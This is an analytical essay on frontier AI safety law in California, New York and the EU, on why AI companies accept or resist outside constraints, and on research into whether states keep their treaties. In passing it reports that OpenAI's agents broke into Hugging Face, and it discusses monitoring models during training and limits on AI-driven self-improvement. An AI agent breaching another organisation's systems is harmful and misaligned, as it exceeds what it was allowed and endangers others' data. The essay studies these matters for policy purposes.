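Neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an outside auditor, although lawmakers in both states considered it. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Later amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 included yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent compliance audits, along with duties like California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

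California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", expert auditors that can apply for official recognition. The company they assess may pay them, but not on terms that depend on the result. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone auditing compliance with state AI law to register. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

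The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to undergo an audit to operate in California. An earlier version would have created a state commission and minimum safety standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments in August that removed both. The law does give companies one reason to volunteer for an audit, which is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

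These laws address part of the problem with embedded evaluators, since an auditor with official recognition has something to lose by going easy on a client. But the company still decides whether to hire an auditor and which one. Newsom sped up both laws by about a year. CalMatters reports that in November the expert panel he had convened recommended closing these gaps by making independent testing compulsory, letting the state revoke auditors' licences, and having it consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would remove most of the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer depend on the company for its next job.

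### Europe's direct duties

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the company changes its own safety policy. The company can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets them.

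The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Law | What a developer must do | Must it follow its own framework? | Maximum fine | How it can change its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | Yes | $1 million per violation | At any time, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
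| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; the duties fall on the state and on auditors | These laws add no such duty | None for developers | These laws set no rule |
| RAISE Act | Register; publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours | It must put the framework into practice, but the penalty for a breach is unclear | $1 million, then $3 million | The company writes the text and must review it at least yearly |
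| AI Act | Document and test models; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The duties come from the Act itself | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Changing the text leaves the duties in place |

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. New York's higher fine is about two days' revenue for the smallest company the RAISE Act covers, and much less for the leading companies. None of these fines comes close to the two months of sales that the company whose model failed its biology test would gain by breaking the rule. An order to withdraw the model would be a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose those sales.

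The EU AI Act's instruction to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is far vaguer than a commitment such as "do not release a model that answers more than 1 in 20 restricted questions". A court can tell more easily whether a company has broken a specific promise than whether it has done enough about a general risk. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use. SB 53 does cover internal use, but only through the precautions the company has chosen to write down.

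### One framework for the law, another for the public

A legal duty to follow their own published commitments gives companies a reason to promise less. In its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and disclosed the delay. If a similar deadline appeared in a framework under SB 53, the same disclosure could expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. A careful lawyer would advise replacing "every three months" with "regularly", or omitting the deadline.

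Suppose publishing a detailed framework earns a company public trust worth 10, and the company has a one in four chance of breaching it at some point, perhaps by accident. If a breach carries no legal penalty, the company publishes the detailed version. If a breach costs 60 in fines and lawsuits, the expected cost is 15, so the company publishes a bare one instead. The detailed version is worth publishing only if a breach costs less than 40. So if a state raises penalties to make companies keep their promises, companies may make fewer of them.

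A company can avoid this choice by writing two documents. It publishes a detailed voluntary policy and collects the 10, and it gives the state a bare framework it is sure to satisfy. Anthropic has two documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the separation, neither of them about avoiding liability. It wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas SB 53 defines the term by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Both reasons are plausible, and a company operating under several laws would probably need some separate paperwork anyway. Mowshowitz is harsher in his commentary on Amodei's second pacing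 essay, where he reads the two documents as proof that Anthropic will, if necessary, write one submission for the law and another "for real". He also worries that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could fairly easily game the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require, if they chose to.

Keeping the scaling policy separate from Anthropic's legal framework probably made little difference to the rewrite of February 2026. Even if the two had been the same document, the company could have dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons, as it did. The separation matters more between rewrites, because California could not fine Anthropic for breaking its legal framework if the company ignored a commitment that appeared only in the scaling policy.

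However, SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, wherever the company makes them, including in the voluntary document. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. So Anthropic could break a promise in its scaling policy but could not lawfully claim to be keeping it.

California could extend the duty of compliance to every safety policy a company publishes, but companies might then publish less. The governor's panel prefers state minimum standards that all AI companies must meet, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Minimum standards would give the state something to enforce even if companies published less, and companies could still make stronger promises elsewhere.

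### When governments change the statutes

A statute still binds a company that changes its mind, but governments can change the statute. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some medical devices, were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. Companies that had spent money to be ready for the original high-risk deadline gained little, and others may now expect the next deadline to be postponed too.

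The main threat to state AI laws in the United States is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order set up a Justice Department task force to argue in court that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or violate free speech rights, and it threatened to withhold federal money from states. But Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that an executive order does not have the preemptive force of an act of Congress.

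In 2025, Amodei opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. He now argues that a federal safety law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A minimum would make the commitment more likely to last, because the state laws would still stand if a later Congress weakened the federal one.

By December 2026, Congress looked unlikely to override state AI laws soon. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that preemption was more or less ruled out for the rest of the session. He expects a public backlash against AI to make it hard to pass in the next Congress, and thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk.

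California may tighten its law in the meantime. The panel's other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design AI. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to follow through, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Stronger rules would also give AI companies more reason to challenge California in court, because a limit on AI research could make a company lose its lead, while having to publish its own framework is only a small burden.

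## What moves AI companies to accept or refuse outside constraints

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies lobbied against some laws and endorsed others, even though a strict law could threaten a company's lead. Two eventually asked for federal rules stricter than California's. Five explanations could account for this behavior. They make different predictions, though a company can have several motives at once.

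| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading off stricter law | Companies offer mild rules when a strong law looks likely | A company asks for more than lawmakers are likely to pass |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large companies support rules that weigh more heavily on smaller ones | Large companies oppose such rules, or ask to exempt small rivals |
| Escaping a race | Companies refuse to slow down alone but accept limits that bind every rival | A company rejects a limit on everyone, or accepts a costly one alone |
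| Winning staff, customers or investors | Companies accept constraints that these people care about and can see | Companies ignore what these people publicly ask for |
| Guarding against their own future leaders | Leaders give outsiders powers that the company cannot take back | Leaders keep the power to remove the constraint |

### Two California bills

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the risks from such models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, mainly to stop the state from penalising a developer before any harm had occurred. The legislature adopted many of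 them, and in August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk backed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

The bill covered only very expensive models, so large companies that wanted rules only they could afford had reason to support it, but three of the richest developers fought it. Their opposition also counts against the race explanation, because the bill would have bound all the leading American developers at once, though a duty to write a safety plan would not have slowed any of them much. Staff opinion did not change the companies' positions either, even though more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged Newsom to sign.

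SB 53, a year later, required much less. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August 2025, warning about the cost of fragmented regulation and asking California to align its rules with federal and international ones. It suggested that the state treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which OpenAI was already joining. This fits the first explanation well, since OpenAI would have the new duty replaced with one it had accepted elsewhere.

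In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei gives a different reason for starting with mild laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the disclosures to show what stricter rules should target. In the June essay, Amodei proposed such rules, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, modeled on aircraft regulation. A company that only wanted weak regulation could have given the same reason for mild laws in 2025, but it would have had no reason to ask for strong regulation once the evidence arrived.

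### Who signed the European code

The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. The AI Act already imposed duties on developers, so signing the code only gave a company an agreed way to show that it met them, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign any chapter, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

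Companies could not head off the AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice, because the Act was already law. Competitive pressure also seems to have mattered little, since the other companies stayed in after Meta refused. They more likely signed to reassure customers. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell AI services to European businesses, which want suppliers that comply with the law. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and gave its main models away, so it had less to gain from reassuring such buyers. xAI accepted the chapter closest to a safety policy it had already drafted and refused the one that threatened its use of training data.

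### Money in elections

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend. It favours one national framework over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups, including one for California races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

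If the first explanation is right, people who expect stricter law would pay to defeat the sponsor of a safety law. Such spending is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller rivals, because the RAISE Act applies only to large developers. But Brockman gave his own money, so the donation shows what OpenAI's president wanted rather than what the company had decided. Anthropic's $20 million shows that the company cared about the outcome, but the money is already spent and does not bind Anthropic to anything.

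### OpenAI changes its position

On 22 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully notes that OpenAI's 2025 letter never named the bill, so the company was changing its emphasis rather than withdrawing a documented objection.

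On 9 September, OpenAI went further by endorsing four California bills and asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes the company admitting that it had not previously supported some of the California bills and had reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities".

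OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. The legislature had already sent all four to Newsom, who signed two the same day. Those two, SB 813 and AB 1405, place their duties on the state and auditors. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which requires risk assessments and child-safety audits for companion chatbots, regulates AI products directly.

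The request to amend SB 53 is better evidence, because OpenAI would have to do the monitoring itself. But it had already expanded its own monitoring by 18 August, so a legal duty might have cost it little extra while forcing competitors to catch up. Both the race explanation and the rivals' costs explanation predict such a request, but only the race explanation predicts that OpenAI would also accept a rule that cost it as much as its competitors.

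The timing is also consistent with the first explanation, since lawmakers were likely to respond to the attack whatever OpenAI did. It is consistent, too, with the simpler explanation that a serious accident changed what OpenAI's leaders believed about the danger. The dates establish only that OpenAI did not act until after the incident, despite two years of warnings from its own staff and other researchers.

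### What laboratory staff asked for

In late July 2026, between the disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's first request, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and gives a rough count of signatures by company, using LinkedIn figures for the number of employees.

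| Company | Signatures counted | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Many people at Meta also signed, but nobody at xAI did. The order of the three companies roughly matches how readily each had accepted regulation. This may be because staff push their employers to accept it, or because people who worry about AI choose to work at Anthropic.

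The letter is the clearest statement of the race explanation by people inside the companies. It describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, so survival required coordination. These reports sound sincere and come from people who can see the pressure first hand. But they also excuse their employers, because they imply that no single company is to blame for going fast.

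The letter is a less useful test of staff influence than its size suggests. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was partly a case of leaders petitioning the government alongside their staff. Both companies endorsed the letter, which asked nothing of them. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz partly agrees but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

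Amodei gives more direct evidence that staff influence AI companies. He says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures and doesn't name a practice. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, so rivals could be copying the wrong things.

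### Amodei's second pacing essay

The anecdote comes from the second pacing essay, published on 30 November 2026. It proposes a federal law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
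2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
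5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In June Amodei had asked only for power over deployment, so the November proposal reaches further into the company. On federal preemption, he says the law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On liability, Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that compliance with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei also rejects the view that lawsuits alone would keep AI safe.

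Critics of Amodei's September essay suspected it was an attempt to avoid regulation. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos wrote that it might be "an effort to preempt government regulation" and noted that pressure was building in Congress and among voters. Ramos was also wary of a standards body run by the companies themselves. In *Slippery slop*, Khan compared the essay with Meta's self-governance initiatives from around 2018. Khan argued that these served mainly to forestall scrutiny while the company hid evidence that its products harmed children.

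The timing of the second essay partly supports the critics. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and promised to regulate AI, and a company that wanted to soften the coming law would make an offer at that moment. But it would normally want something in return, such as protection from state laws or from lawsuits, and Amodei asks for neither. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This is the best evidence against the first explanation in Anthropic's case, though it would be stronger if the law were likely to pass soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted, and a company risks little by asking for a strict law while a veto is likely.

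The essay's main argument for compulsion is that companies are in a race, and a single company that defects can put the public at risk even if all the others behave safely. The blogger Scott Alexander has asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer. His answer would help to test how far the race explains Anthropic's conduct. Amodei's essay gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get there first, AI has great benefits, and Anthropic believes it can build AI safely. A pause that bound everyone would remove only the first. So the race may explain why Anthropic does not slow down more by itself, but not why it wants to keep building.

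Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had postponed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says it may grow longer.

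OpenAI had also accepted some competitive harm by acting alone. Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, and said that pausing work on their most capable models in September had hurt OpenAI competitively.

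Under a strict version of the race explanation, no company would give up any time. A looser version, in which companies give up weeks but not years, could still be true. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days.

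A wish to please investors does not explain the delay well. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to attract buyers in the offering, and shareholders rarely welcome a later product. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had pointed to the tension in September, when Anthropic was preparing to list and xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

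### Rules that only large companies can afford

Economists have long warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Critics argue that large AI companies ask for safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson makes this argument when he calls their safety campaign a "moat" strategy, as does AI Central, which reports the remark. Frontier developers already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, while mid-sized companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to set these up from scratch.

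A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law costs every company $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, 4 per cent for one earning $500 million, and 40 per cent for one earning $50 million.

The objection that safety rules hold back smaller competitors has little force for most start-ups, because the rules exempt them or require less of them. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, though smaller developers of frontier models must still report on new models and critical incidents. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. Amodei's June proposal covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and OpenAI wants federal duties to fall on a small group of well-resourced laboratories, not on start-ups or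 researchers. The objection has more force for a challenger just above the threshold, which would spend a far larger share of its revenue on compliance than the leaders would.

Limits on speed are harder to judge than limits based on size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If a law capped every developer's rate of improvement equally, the companies would stay in their current order, with Anthropic at or near the front. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would instead hold back the leader while others caught up. Amodei's fourth principle looks more like the second design, but his fifth could produce either one. The tighter controls he requests on chip exports to China would plainly hurt rivals, although he defends them on national security grounds.

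The record before 2026 counts against the charge that AI companies in general want regulation as a moat against competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Meta refused the European code, and the largest political donations went to groups fighting state rules. Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when doing so drew accusations of capture, and its record is more consistent than most. But the charge is also hardest to rule out for Anthropic, because a company that markets itself as careful gains an advantage when the law holds its competitors to similar standards.

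### Signing for less than they had asked

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 committed its six signatories to less than they had publicly demanded, according to AI Central. The gap is clearest for Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the month, Anthropic's Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown and OpenAI's Altman had agreed, and OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules. Both companies then signed a voluntary list of controls that, according to the newsletter, every signatory already had in some form.

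The voluntary accord is better explained by companies wanting to head off stricter law than by their wanting to escape a race. It had no penalties and so could not stop a rival from going faster, which left almost no benefit for a company that mainly wanted to escape the race. But a company that wanted to avoid a statute got a president's promise of "tremendous self-regulation". The accord's suggestion that its measures might later become law also fits the explanation that companies accept rules to raise their rivals' costs, because the signatories would have helped write rules they already met.

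The companies' reason for signing may have been innocent: Trump had rejected any significant slowdown, so the accord may have been the most on offer. Signing did not prevent a company from asking for more, and Anthropic did so two months later, which suggests that it had not accepted the accord as a substitute for law.

### Leaders who say they distrust themselves

AI company leaders may also accept outside constraints because they are uneasy about their own companies' power. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told CBS News in September that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology, and that this made him uncomfortable. Asked whether he would give it up to government, he said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, but that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democracies (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).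 His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) includes AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to entrench their own power.

If that worry drove Anthropic's choices, the company would give outsiders powers it could not take back. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did this in part in 2023, and a government power to block internal training would go much further. But Anthropic set the 14-day wait, the training delay and the pause in releases itself, and can end each without anyone's consent. When it listed its shares, its founders took a majority of the general votes, and founders and employees together can reportedly overrule the trust. OpenAI accepted its strongest outside constraint, its undertakings to two attorneys general, as part of a restructuring that it needed them not to oppose.

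## Whether states keep the constraints they accept

No frontier safety policy is older than 2023, so AI companies have had little time to show whether they will stay within outside limits. States have been signing treaties for far longer, and researchers have studied whether they keep them. By the 1990s, early research had led a group of lawyers and political scientists to conclude that states generally comply with their treaties and that this takes very little enforcement. They argued that failures to comply usually result from vague wording, weak administration or an economic shock, so other members should offer help instead of punishment.

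### High compliance with easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but suspect that most treaties ask for little. They imagine a school board member whose district's orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less after budget cuts. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. Governments also choose their treaties, and few will spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

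To compare treaties fairly, Downs and colleagues propose measuring depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A 20 per cent cap on tariffs is deep if tariffs would otherwise be 100 per cent, and shallow if they would be 21 per cent. Nobody can observe what tariffs would have been, so researchers have to estimate it from the level at signing or the earlier trend.

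Deeper treaties need heavier penalties. Suppose a state gains G in the period when it cheats, then loses L in each of the next n periods because its partner stops cooperating. If it values each period at δ times the one before, it has no reason to cheat as long as

G < L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

With δ at 0.95, the value that Downs and colleagues use, a cheat loses 1.85L from two periods of punishment and 19L from permanent punishment. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

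The argument does not depend on the illustrative payoffs used to calculate those percentages. Even if states have kept shallow treaties with little enforcement, we don't know whether they would keep deep ones.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to impose such restrictions. In a study published in 2000, Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to restrict payments, after controlling for factors such as economic growth and currency reserves. Simmons argued that signing constrains a government because investors would think worse of it if it broke a legal promise.

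von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, or 26 per cent. Other countries did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent. However, future signatories had changed their behaviour well before they signed. Starting about four years beforehand, the share with restrictions fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. The IMF encouraged this sequence, usually pressing a country to lift its restrictions first and to sign afterwards.

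Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If the people who take it differ from those who don't, comparing the two groups cannot show what the drug did. Researchers can control for differences they can measure, but a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure, and it probably affects both whether a country signs and whether it restricts payments.

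Von Stein's method tries to allow for this. In simplified form, it starts with two equations:

inclination to sign = θ + wγ + μ

inclination to restrict = α + xβ + ε

Here w and x are the factors that researchers can measure, γ and β are their effects, and θ and α are baselines. Everything unmeasured goes into μ and ε. If countries with high μ tend to have low ε, an ordinary regression will overstate how much the treaty restrains them, because some of the restraint comes from these hidden factors. Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories, and allowed μ and ε to be correlated in each group. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year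 without restrictions and had almost no effect after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government that intends to keep its word is more likely to sign, and its signature may still help it resist a later temptation to break that word. It may also have lifted its restrictions early because it was preparing to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the fall in restrictions before signing.

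They also questioned von Stein's statistics. When they reran the model without its correction for hidden factors, the first-year effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Selection therefore explained only about four points of the gap between the two studies. Most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. They also pointed out that one variable in the model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes such estimates unreliable.

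They tried to pair each new signatory with a similar country that had not signed, matching countries on their restrictions over the previous four years and on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories.

| Method | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of country-years | 50 points |
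| Simmons's original model | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein's correction for hidden factors | 13 points in the first year, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins's matched pairs | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

The matched estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from 4 to 43 points for the year after signing, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. In one of the matched samples, about two thirds of the signatories were still restricting payments the year before they signed. The IMF generally did not let a country sign while it had restrictions in place, so part of the drop in restrictions was a condition of signing. The matched comparison also ends one year after signing, so it cannot test von Stein's finding that the effect fades.

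Both sides accept that the countries that signed were already different from those that did not. The treaty still has some effect even in the lowest figures that Simmons and Hopkins discuss. One year after its last restriction, a country had a 24 per cent chance of returning to restrictions if it had not signed, and 11 per cent if it had. But about half of the 50-point gap in the raw data disappears when researchers control for the obvious differences. In a later review of research on treaty violations, Simmons calls the available methods of correcting for selection "highly imperfect".

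### Pooling the studies

The IMF case concerns one article of one treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) draws on a search for every quantitative study of what treaties between more than two countries had achieved. The researchers screened 24,096 records and found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to pool, providing 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

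Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian law or maritime matters. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty in the sample, including an association with more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which contains little about children, was associated with less child labour.

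Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better treaty results was including an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by many countries tended to do worse than those negotiated by smaller groups, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

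These results support Downs and colleagues on enforcement, but less firmly than the study's title suggests. Pooling studies does not remove their selection effects. States may also accept enforcement mainly on subjects where they already intend to comply. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade, Hoffman and colleagues converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which compares the estimate with its margin of error. A small effect in a large study can therefore score as highly as a large effect in a small study. Some treaties may have shown no benefit because there were few good studies of them.

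Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. The IMF data suggest another explanation, that governments sign when they are already changing course.

### Human rights treaties and the people who use them

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries' records on matters such as torture, fair trials and civil liberties. Countries that had ratified treaties did not reliably behave better than the others, and in some cases their records were worse than expected. One reason, according to Poirier and Hoffman, is that a repressive government can gain diplomatic credit for signing and face few consequences for what it does next. Treaties may also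 seem more harmful than they are, because they can lead monitors to look harder and record more abuses.

When treaty members behave better than non-members, researchers often attribute the difference to a selection effect, as Hencken Ritter (2011) notes. Hencken Ritter adds that effective domestic courts restrain repression even without a treaty. A treaty might therefore have the most effect where local people can use it.

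Simmons developed this idea in a 2009 book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, which found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither settled democracies nor settled dictatorships. In these countries, lawyers can cite a treaty in court and campaigners can organise around it. People in settled democracies have less need of a treaty, and people in harsh dictatorships cannot safely invoke one. Koremenos (2011) studied how governments write treaties and reached a compatible conclusion, that an agreement that leaves out enforcement may still have some force. Simmons's finding is also consistent with Hathaway's, because an average over 166 countries can hide a benefit that appears in only some of them.

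### How states leave

Compliance studies usually examine how states behave while they are members of a treaty, but states can also leave. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. The number generally rose over time, but so did the number of states and treaties. Helfer describes withdrawal as infrequent but a regular part of how states use treaties. Withdrawal doesn't always mean that a state wants fewer constraints, because ratifying a replacement treaty automatically ends membership in some older ones.

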